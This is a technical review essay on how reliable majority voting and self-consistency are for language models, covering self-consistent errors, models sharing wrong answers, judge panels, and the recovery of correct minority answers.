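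The extreme case of wrong consensus is an error that appears in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Larger models in these families therefore make fewer errors overall, but a greater proportion of their errors are self-consistent.

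Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. One method clusters the samples by meaning and treats an answer as suspect when the samples are scattered across clusters. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The drop follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the samples never disagree on them and the method relies on disagreement.

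The other methods give better evidence that self-consistent errors really are harder to detect, since they don't compare samples. When the researchers asked a model whether its answer was true and read off the probability of "True", the detection score fell from 0.67–0.85 on varying errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones. The score of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. The activations still held some trace of the error, and adding a second model's activations improved detection.

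### Does a fixed preference explain wrong consensus?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues asked what makes samples agree strongly on a wrong answer. One possible cause is a fixed bias toward that answer, which is enough to make independent samples agree.

To test this, they set aside one batch of samples with a wrong winner. From the other batches on the same question, they estimated how often the model gives the correct answer and how it divides its errors among the wrong ones. They then simulated many votes with these probabilities and averaged the agreement rate over the votes with a wrong winner. Dividing this average by the agreement rate in the batches set aside gives the share of the observed agreement that a fixed preference reproduces, where 1 means all of it.

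For the gpt-4.1 family in Ding's data, the simulation reproduced 0.81 to 0.93 of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. When it instead spread wrong samples evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 0.34 to 0.55. Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to particular questions. The researchers also collected new samples from five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. For these, the share was 1.00 to 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Further simulations showed that it exceeded 1 only because the preferences for particular wrong answers were estimated from just three other batches.

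As Zhang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't establish that wrong consensus has an additional cause in OpenAI's models. Every gpt-4.1 batch came from Ding's participants, whose prompts varied, while every Qwen and Gemma batch came from one fixed prompt at one temperature. The sampling procedure seems more likely than the model family to explain the difference. Samples from a fixed model, prompt and temperature are independent, so a fixed preference has to reproduce their agreement, and a share near 1 mainly confirms that the method works. If each participant's prompt shifts the preferences, an estimate from one person's batch will fit another's poorly. When the researchers let the simulated preferences vary between batches, the simulation produced more agreement than they had observed on AIME, so no shortfall remained. Sampling gpt-4.1 with a single fixed prompt would show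 whether the model or the sampling procedure is responsible.

The analysis also doesn't explain where the preferences come from. It can't distinguish a misconception in the training data from a misleading phrase in the question or a wrong answer key.

### Newer models make fewer errors but still repeat them

The models discussed so far are all small or weaker than the best models of late 2026. Other researchers have tested newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are also weaker than the current best, but they make far fewer errors than gpt-4.1.

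Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples from each of several models on 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. For the six larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all five samples agreed on 89% to 95% of the questions. When one of these models missed a question, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times, and voting added less than two percentage points of accuracy. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none of its correct ones wrong. GPT-5's voted answers were right 99.0% of the time, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers could have been wrong. A model can therefore repeat most of its errors in every sample and still be right nearly every time its samples agree, if it makes few errors overall.

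Results are less favourable on harder material. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about what a video implies without showing it. A vote over three samples scored 77.38, slightly below the 78.54 for a single call, so voting brought no benefit. At least two of the three samples often shared the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

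In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. The models were wrong in 8.7% of 23,170 observations, and 60% of those errors had a consistency of 0.8 or more. In 78% of these high-consistency errors, every version of the question produced the same wrong answer. Altering the question is a more demanding test than resampling the same prompt, so these errors are not just reactions to one wording. Accepting only the consistent answers would still have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

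How much a high agreement rate should raise one's trust in an answer follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an answer are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, and

odds given high agreement = overall odds × (share of correct answers with high agreement / share of wrong answers with high agreement)

In the finance data, 92.5% of correct answers and 60.2% of wrong ones were highly consistent, so high consistency multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The same calculation on the GPQA figures from Bahuguna and Ding gives similar multipliers:

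| Model and questions | Threshold | Correct overall | Correct above the threshold | Correct below it | Multiplier for high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 0.75 | 31% | 29% | 32% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 0.75 | 37% | 53% | 30% | 1.9 |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 0.8 | 48% | 52% | 35% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 0.8 | 91% | 94% | 66% | 1.5 |

The studies define agreement somewhat differently, so small differences between the multipliers mean little. But every multiplier is below 2, while accuracy above the agreement threshold ranges from 29% to 94%. Agreed answers from the newer models are more reliable mainly because those models are right more often on these questions. Low agreement can be much stronger evidence than high agreement. In the finance data, the odds of a correct answer were about 10 to 1 overall but about 2 to 1 when agreement was low.

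### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of this reasoning on agreement by comparing the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Two sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge questions eight times each.

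For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer:

Σ over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that give answer a. If four of five wrong samples agree, this is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. With reasoning on, the average was higher in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the smaller model it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. A model that reasons gets fewer questions wrong, and those that remain might simply be ones with a more tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and reasoning still made the errors more alike in all nine combinations with enough data.

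Voting is less effective when errors are more alike, but reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which this mattered. The share of questions that fewer than half of the samples answered correctly fell from 47.0% to 33.9% for the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, and from 37% to 14% on average across all ten combinations. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the competition mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off.

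Althoubi offers this concentration of errors as the missing explanation for why agreement failed in Bahuguna's tests. It can be only a partial explanation, because Bahuguna's two models had no separate reasoning mode and their samples still agreed on wrong answers. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness across Althoubi's mix of easy and hard questions, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.96. The AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning on than off.

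Lucky guesses limit how well any such signal can work on multiple-choice questions. In Althoubi's example, Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its GPQA answers right. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, it could reliably answer only 18%, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. No signal from the model's own output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC under this assumption is 0.735; agreement reached 0.605. By the same reasoning, nearly nine in ten of the correct answers from Bahuguna's Llama model would have been guesses, which helps to explain why its agreement rate was useless as a signal.

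Weighting votes by other signs of confidence didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight model settings and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Deciding where to spend samples and checks

An agreement rate can save computation even when it gives little indication of whether the answer is right. Ding simulated a program that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. It needed an average of 19.8 samples per entry instead of 50, and its winners were wrong 60.3% of the time, exactly as often as with all 50 samples. Early stopping works because a clear leader after a few samples, right or wrong, will usually still lead after 50.

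The level of agreement can also show where a second opinion would be most useful. In the data from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, the least consistent tenth of the answers contained 40% of the errors. A reviewer who checked only that tenth would find about four times as many errors as in a random tenth, but would miss the other 60%.

However, passing low-agreement questions to another model helps only if that model answers them better than the first. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement GPQA questions on to the next larger model, ending with gpt-4.1. Using mini for every question gave 40% accuracy, but the system reached at most 36% because gpt-4.1 was no better at the questions it received.

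An agreement threshold also needs to be tested on the kind of question it will be used for. Among answers with an agreement rate of at least 0.8, 6% were wrong on the finance questions and 48% were wrong with gpt-4.1 on GPQA. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this error rate on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on the threshold, and publishing it alongside the agreement rate.

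## Do different models share the same wrong answers?

If a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples from that model won't correct it, but another model's most common answer might be right. Polling several models would then work better than polling one repeatedly, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Researchers have looked for shared mistakes on leaderboards, law questions, forecasts and judging tasks, and have usually found correlated errors, meaning mistakes that coincide more often than they would if the models erred independently.

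### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that store each model's answer to each multiple-choice question. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

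| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.333 |

When two models both answer a HELM question wrong, random choices among its three wrong options would match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random choices would match a ninth of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choices would. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, especially when both models in the pair were accurate.

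The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If instead 75% of the wrong answers to a question go to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the last, two models that draw their wrong answers independently from these proportions will match with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.6. The HELM figure could therefore arise without any special link between the models if most questions had one tempting wrong option, though a vote would fail on those questions with or without such a link.

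Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if each model gave the correct option its average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models average 70% on the correct one of four options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, and an observed agreement of 0.64 gives a similarity of 0.25. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

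Faulty answer keys could explain part of this trend. Suppose 1% of a benchmark's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models answer them correctly. Those questions make up a thirtieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but a third for a model that scores 97%. Very accurate models would then seem to share errors on questions they had all answered correctly.

Correlations between forecast errors also need careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, and Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise".

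But both errors contain the same outcome, and this alone can produce a high correlation. For forecasts that have nothing to do with each other or with the outcome, and that vary equally, the correlation is

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half of the outcomes are yes, their variance is 0.25. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 have a variance of 0.0625, and the correlation comes to 0.8. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error.

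### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes that

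probability that model j is correct on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the result into a probability. When Jo and colleagues treated all items as equally easy, the models' remaining errors were strongly correlated. Most of the correlation disappeared when they let easiness vary, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

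The models may still have chosen the same wrong answers. Jo and colleagues counted each answer option as a separate item, so an option's "difficulty" includes how often models in general choose it. Their adjustment attributes the shared choices to the questions instead of to the models. The wrong option still wins a vote on one of those questions, whichever way the shared choices are explained.

The attribution is also uncertain because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because any question they all missed looked hard. It reappeared when they added models from other developers that could answer some of those questions. They also proved that a flexible enough description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

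In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli used disagreement among them to measure difficulty independently of the models. If the models had erred independently at each level of difficulty, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

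This seems to contradict Jo and colleagues, but sentences that divide people don't necessarily mislead models. Difficulty estimated from models' answers could explain much more. Kohli's data do point to at least one shared bias. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the pairs.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

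Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each, at temperature zero and without web access. The results show how much depends on what one compares a vote with:

| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Least accurate model (Command R) | 57.7% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
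| Most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

Fifteen independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote fell well short of this because the models' errors were correlated. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat inflated. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

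Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten percentage points above their average. Manrique and colleagues still conclude that it "does not help", which is true in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using the best model is better than voting, but identifying it requires questions with known answers. Without them, voting is a better choice than picking a model at random.

They also take the 98.4% as a sign that the models' combined knowledge includes the answer and that voting fails to recover it. Coverage on multiple-choice questions can't support this conclusion, because fifteen people guessing blindly among four options would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

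Elsewhere, too, panels have rarely beaten their best member. Kohli's panel of nine judges did about as well as its best judge on the first dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the group's vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

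Kohli expresses the loss of independence as an effective number of votes, using the same formula that gives the effective number of samples on a benchmark. With an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes. A panel with a small effective number can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge.

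### The ceiling on any vote

When every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no vote among them can pick the right answer. Chen calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate and points out that it limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the models' answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, all 67 models in Chen's pool failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A perfect selector could therefore have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

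Researchers usually report correlations between pairs of models, but Chen shows that these don't determine the co-failure rate. They don't determine the accuracy of a vote either. Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions and each gets two wrong:

| A misses | B misses | C misses | At least one correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 75% | 75% |
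| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 100% | 25% |

In both rows, each model is right on half of the questions and each pair of models shares exactly one error, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In the top row, all three models are wrong on one question, and the majority is right on the other three. In the bottom row, at least one model is right on every question, but the majority is wrong on three of the four. A set of models can therefore have a higher ceiling but a much less accurate majority vote.

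Models all fail on the same problem more often than expected from the pairwise correlations between their errors. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to these correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. Chen's estimate of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

The ceiling also depends on the format of the questions. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, asked for free answers and had five language models grade them. On 10 of the 79, no model answered correctly. Chen interprets this as a property of open-ended tasks, but lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions could explain the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance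 of all of them missing a given question would be less than one in a million.

### Can a vote find the truth without a verifier?

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether any way of combining answers can replace a verifier, an outside check such as a proof checker or a test suite. They drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures from each of five open-weight models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. Every question had two possible answers. There were 100 questions each on general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events after the models' training, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

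The researchers compared five rules:

- a majority vote;
- the single most confident answer;
- a vote weighted by confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular each voter expected its answer to be;
- the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

With 125 votes per question, none of the voting rules consistently beat a single sample, whether the votes came from one model or from all five. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as chance.

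The benchmarks were too small to rule out modest gains. With 100 questions, the margins of error are roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. On BoolQ, majority voting within one model changed accuracy by −0.1 to +5.9 points.

The worst results for voting are also suspect. On Com2Sense, majority voting lowered the reported accuracy of three models by more than 20 points, in one case from 62.5% for an average sample to 38.9% for the majority answer. For both figures to be right, that model's samples would have to split fairly evenly on most of the questions. Close votes often change when repeated, but the winning answer on Com2Sense differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring error seems more likely than a real drop of that size.

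#### A benchmark of questions that models failed

On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, individual samples were right 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that models are systematically drawn to wrong answers. However, the exam's makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, so they selected for questions that draw models to wrong answers.

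A benchmark that keeps only the questions one model fails can't show how often a consensus is wrong on ordinary questions. Suppose all models give the same answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 800 of those answers are right. The benchmark would keep the remaining 200, and a vote among the other models would be wrong on every one, though the same vote would be right on 80% of the original 1,000.

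The five open-weight models weren't the ones the exam's makers had used for screening, so their scores are still some evidence of shared errors. If their errors had been unrelated to the screening models' errors, the selection wouldn't have lowered their accuracy. Scores so far below 50% suggest that questions that mislead one group of models tend to mislead others too.

#### Why voting works in mathematics

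Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also argue that combining answers succeeds in mathematics "because verifiers can filter out wrong answers", not because agreement indicates truth. But majority voting uses no verifier, and it greatly improved PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school math problems. Their own data are consistent with this. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a competition benchmark, and the most frequent answer was correct on 74% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model.

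Voting works on these problems because the correct answer is usually the most common one, whereas a verifier can also find a correct answer that only a few samples reached. On two-option questions, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half of the votes to win, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call these questions the most favourable setting for polling.

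### Why do models share errors?

Sometimes all the models lack the information they need to answer a question. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten law questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two of these referred to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. Another contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Choosing different models would not have made a vote reliable on such questions.

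Tempting wrong options are another cause. In two of the ten law questions, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", and all 15 models chose something more concrete. Wrong options that tempt models may also tempt people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compares models' simulated answers with people's answers on 502 reading-comprehension questions. The models picked out the wrong option that attracted the most people on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% expected by chance.

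Models can also give the same wrong answer when the question isn't multiple choice. MATH problems are free-response, yet when several of the models tested by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues got one wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some mistakes in algebra or in reading a problem are presumably easy for any solver to make.

A common origin explains only part of the agreement. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different base architectures, choose the same wrong option about 40% of the time when both are wrong. Sharing a company adds 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 8. Random wrong choices would match only 13% of the time, so most of the excess agreement remains when models share neither. Models from different companies can still be connected, however.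 On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes their shared errors to this. In the study, four model families answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers departed from the expected frequencies in almost the same directions and by similar amounts. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the four families also have similar training methods, which could produce the same errors.

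Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to remove the influence of knowledge by showing models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A shared preference for one letter can't explain this, because kappa already accounts for how often each model picks each letter. The models must have responded similarly to something in the strings. For instance, a capital B in a string might have made several models more likely to choose option B. Shared factual knowledge therefore can't be the only cause of correlated answers, though similar training text could have produced these shared responses.

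There is some evidence that training affects which errors models share. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares the errors that chat-type models make when labelling political texts. In one dataset, when at least one model in a pair mislabelled a text, both did so 52% of the time, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that researchers train on labelled examples of the task itself, seemed to draw the boundaries between categories differently. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

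Separating the effect of data from that of training would require comparing models that differ only in the text they were trained on, and models that differ only in how they were trained. These researchers mostly compared existing chat models, which tend to be similar in both data and training.

### When does mixing models help?

Combining models helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% to compare combining answers from different models with sampling the best single model repeatedly. With three answers per method, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate, and it was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated samples from one model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points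 and could have been chance.

Choosing models from different families may matter less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

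p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims will get past both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured this with classifiers that read true-or-false judgments from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

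Mixing models helps most clearly with numerical estimates. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B to estimate a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price from photographs, with 100 images of each kind. The median of the three models' estimates at temperature zero was closer to the truth than 68% of the individual estimates, on average. Repeated sampling at higher temperatures brought no significant improvement.

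The median did well because the models were sometimes biased in opposite directions. In one example, two models underestimated a person's weight and Llama overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any model's typical guess. If all three estimates are too low, the median is too low as well and does no better than a typical guess. As with the law questions, the median beat an average model but not always the best one. It could also still be inaccurate. For product prices, it was off by 45% on average even when the prompt included the product's title.

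Opposite errors can cancel this way only when answers lie on a scale. If one model guesses 60 kilograms and another 80, a program can average them to get 70, but it can't average options A and C on a law exam.

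## Can a correct minority answer be recovered?

When a majority vote is wrong, the correct answer may be missing from the samples or present with too few votes. A missing answer has to come from another source, such as a program or another model. Recovering an outvoted answer requires evidence about the sampled answers beyond their vote counts.

### How often is the correct answer among the samples?

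Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured both problems on 150 questions from five recent mathematics competitions. Three open-weight reasoning models (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) answered each question 16 times. Averaged over the models, the most frequent answer was correct on 78.4% of questions, and coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 answers 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%).

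A selector that always recognised the correct answer would gain 9.3 percentage points over voting. The other 12.3 points of error would remain, because the models never produced the correct answer on those questions.

The shortlist doesn't have to be long. When Ma and Zhang kept only the five most frequent answers to each question, they lost few of the correct ones.

### Rescues and regressions

A method that tries to improve on a vote will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang call any replacement of the vote's winner an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a regression if it does the reverse. With N cases, O overrides, R rescues and D regressions,

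change in accuracy = (R − D) / N = (O / N) × (R / O − D / O)

Suppose a method overrides 10 of 100 votes, with five rescues, three regressions and two swaps of one wrong answer for another. Accuracy rises by two points. A method that makes only two overrides, both of them rescues, gains the same two points with no regressions, so reporting only accuracy hides the difference between the two methods.

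To compare ways of finding a better answer, Ma and Zhang collected eight more attempts at each question and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. The attempts were either further reasoning by the same model, Python programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or reasoning by a second "helper" model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over models or pairs of models.

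| Agreement required | More reasoning, same model | Executed programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model had almost no effect, as one would expect when sampling again from the same distribution. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts gave the same wrong answer. They agreed on a different answer in less than 5% of these cases, and in most cases their answers were scattered.

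Programs repeated a wrong winner only 11% of the time at the same threshold. When five of the eight programs had to agree to override the vote, they made 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed the regressions and lost few rescues. The main obstacle was getting enough working programs. In two thirds of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one of the eight programs gave no usable answer, which made a unanimous override impossible.

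Running the code seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran a set of programs or asked the model to predict what the same programs would print. Running them led to 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. However, the 15 overrides came from only five questions, and a program that runs may still solve the wrong problem.

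A stricter threshold can only remove overrides, so a fall in regressions doesn't show that the remaining overrides are more reliable. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of eight had to agree, but 54% when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from five questions, too few to show that unanimity makes a helper less reliable.

### Is the stronger model better on its own?

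The gains from a more accurate helper look large, but anyone who has that helper could also use it alone. These are the accuracies at the five-of-eight threshold:

| Base model (vote of 16) | Helper | Combined | Helper alone, 16 samples | Helper alone, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B (69.6%) | gpt-oss-20b | 76.7% | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| R1-8B (69.6%) | Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (81.3%) | Qwen3-30B | 86.0% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

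In both pairs with R1-8B, voting on the helper's eight samples alone did at least as well as combining them with the base model's 16. Only the last pair scored above its stronger member, and its 1.8-point lead could be chance (interval −0.7 to +4.4). As with the law questions, though, using only the stronger model requires knowing which one it is.

Asking a model to judge the candidate answers gave mixed results. When the larger gpt-oss-120b chose among R1-8B's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another. On GPQA Diamond, Ma and Zhang showed R1-8B its candidate answers, had it write further solutions, and overrode the vote only when these all agreed on a different answer. All 13 overrides replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, but 353 disputed votes were eligible for an override.

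### The surprisingly popular answer

Psychologists and economists were looking for ways to recover what a minority of people know long before anyone polled language models. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed also asking each voter to predict how other people will vote. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

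One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average.

Prelec and colleagues work through this with idealised voters. Suppose the voters start with odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. They know that "yes" would get 95% of the votes if it is (20 out of 21, to be exact) and 67% if it isn't. Each voter then treats their own vote as a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter is 67% confident in "yes" and so predicts

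0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86%

for the share of yes votes. A no voter is 83% confident in "no" and predicts 71%. Since two thirds of the voters say yes, the average prediction is 81%, well above the actual 67%, and the rule returns "no".

The second column of the following table applies the same reasoning to whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Here the voters start with odds of 2 to 1 against, and "yes" would get 67% of the votes if true and 17% if false.

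| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right, even with perfectly rational voters. The predictions distinguish the two questions.

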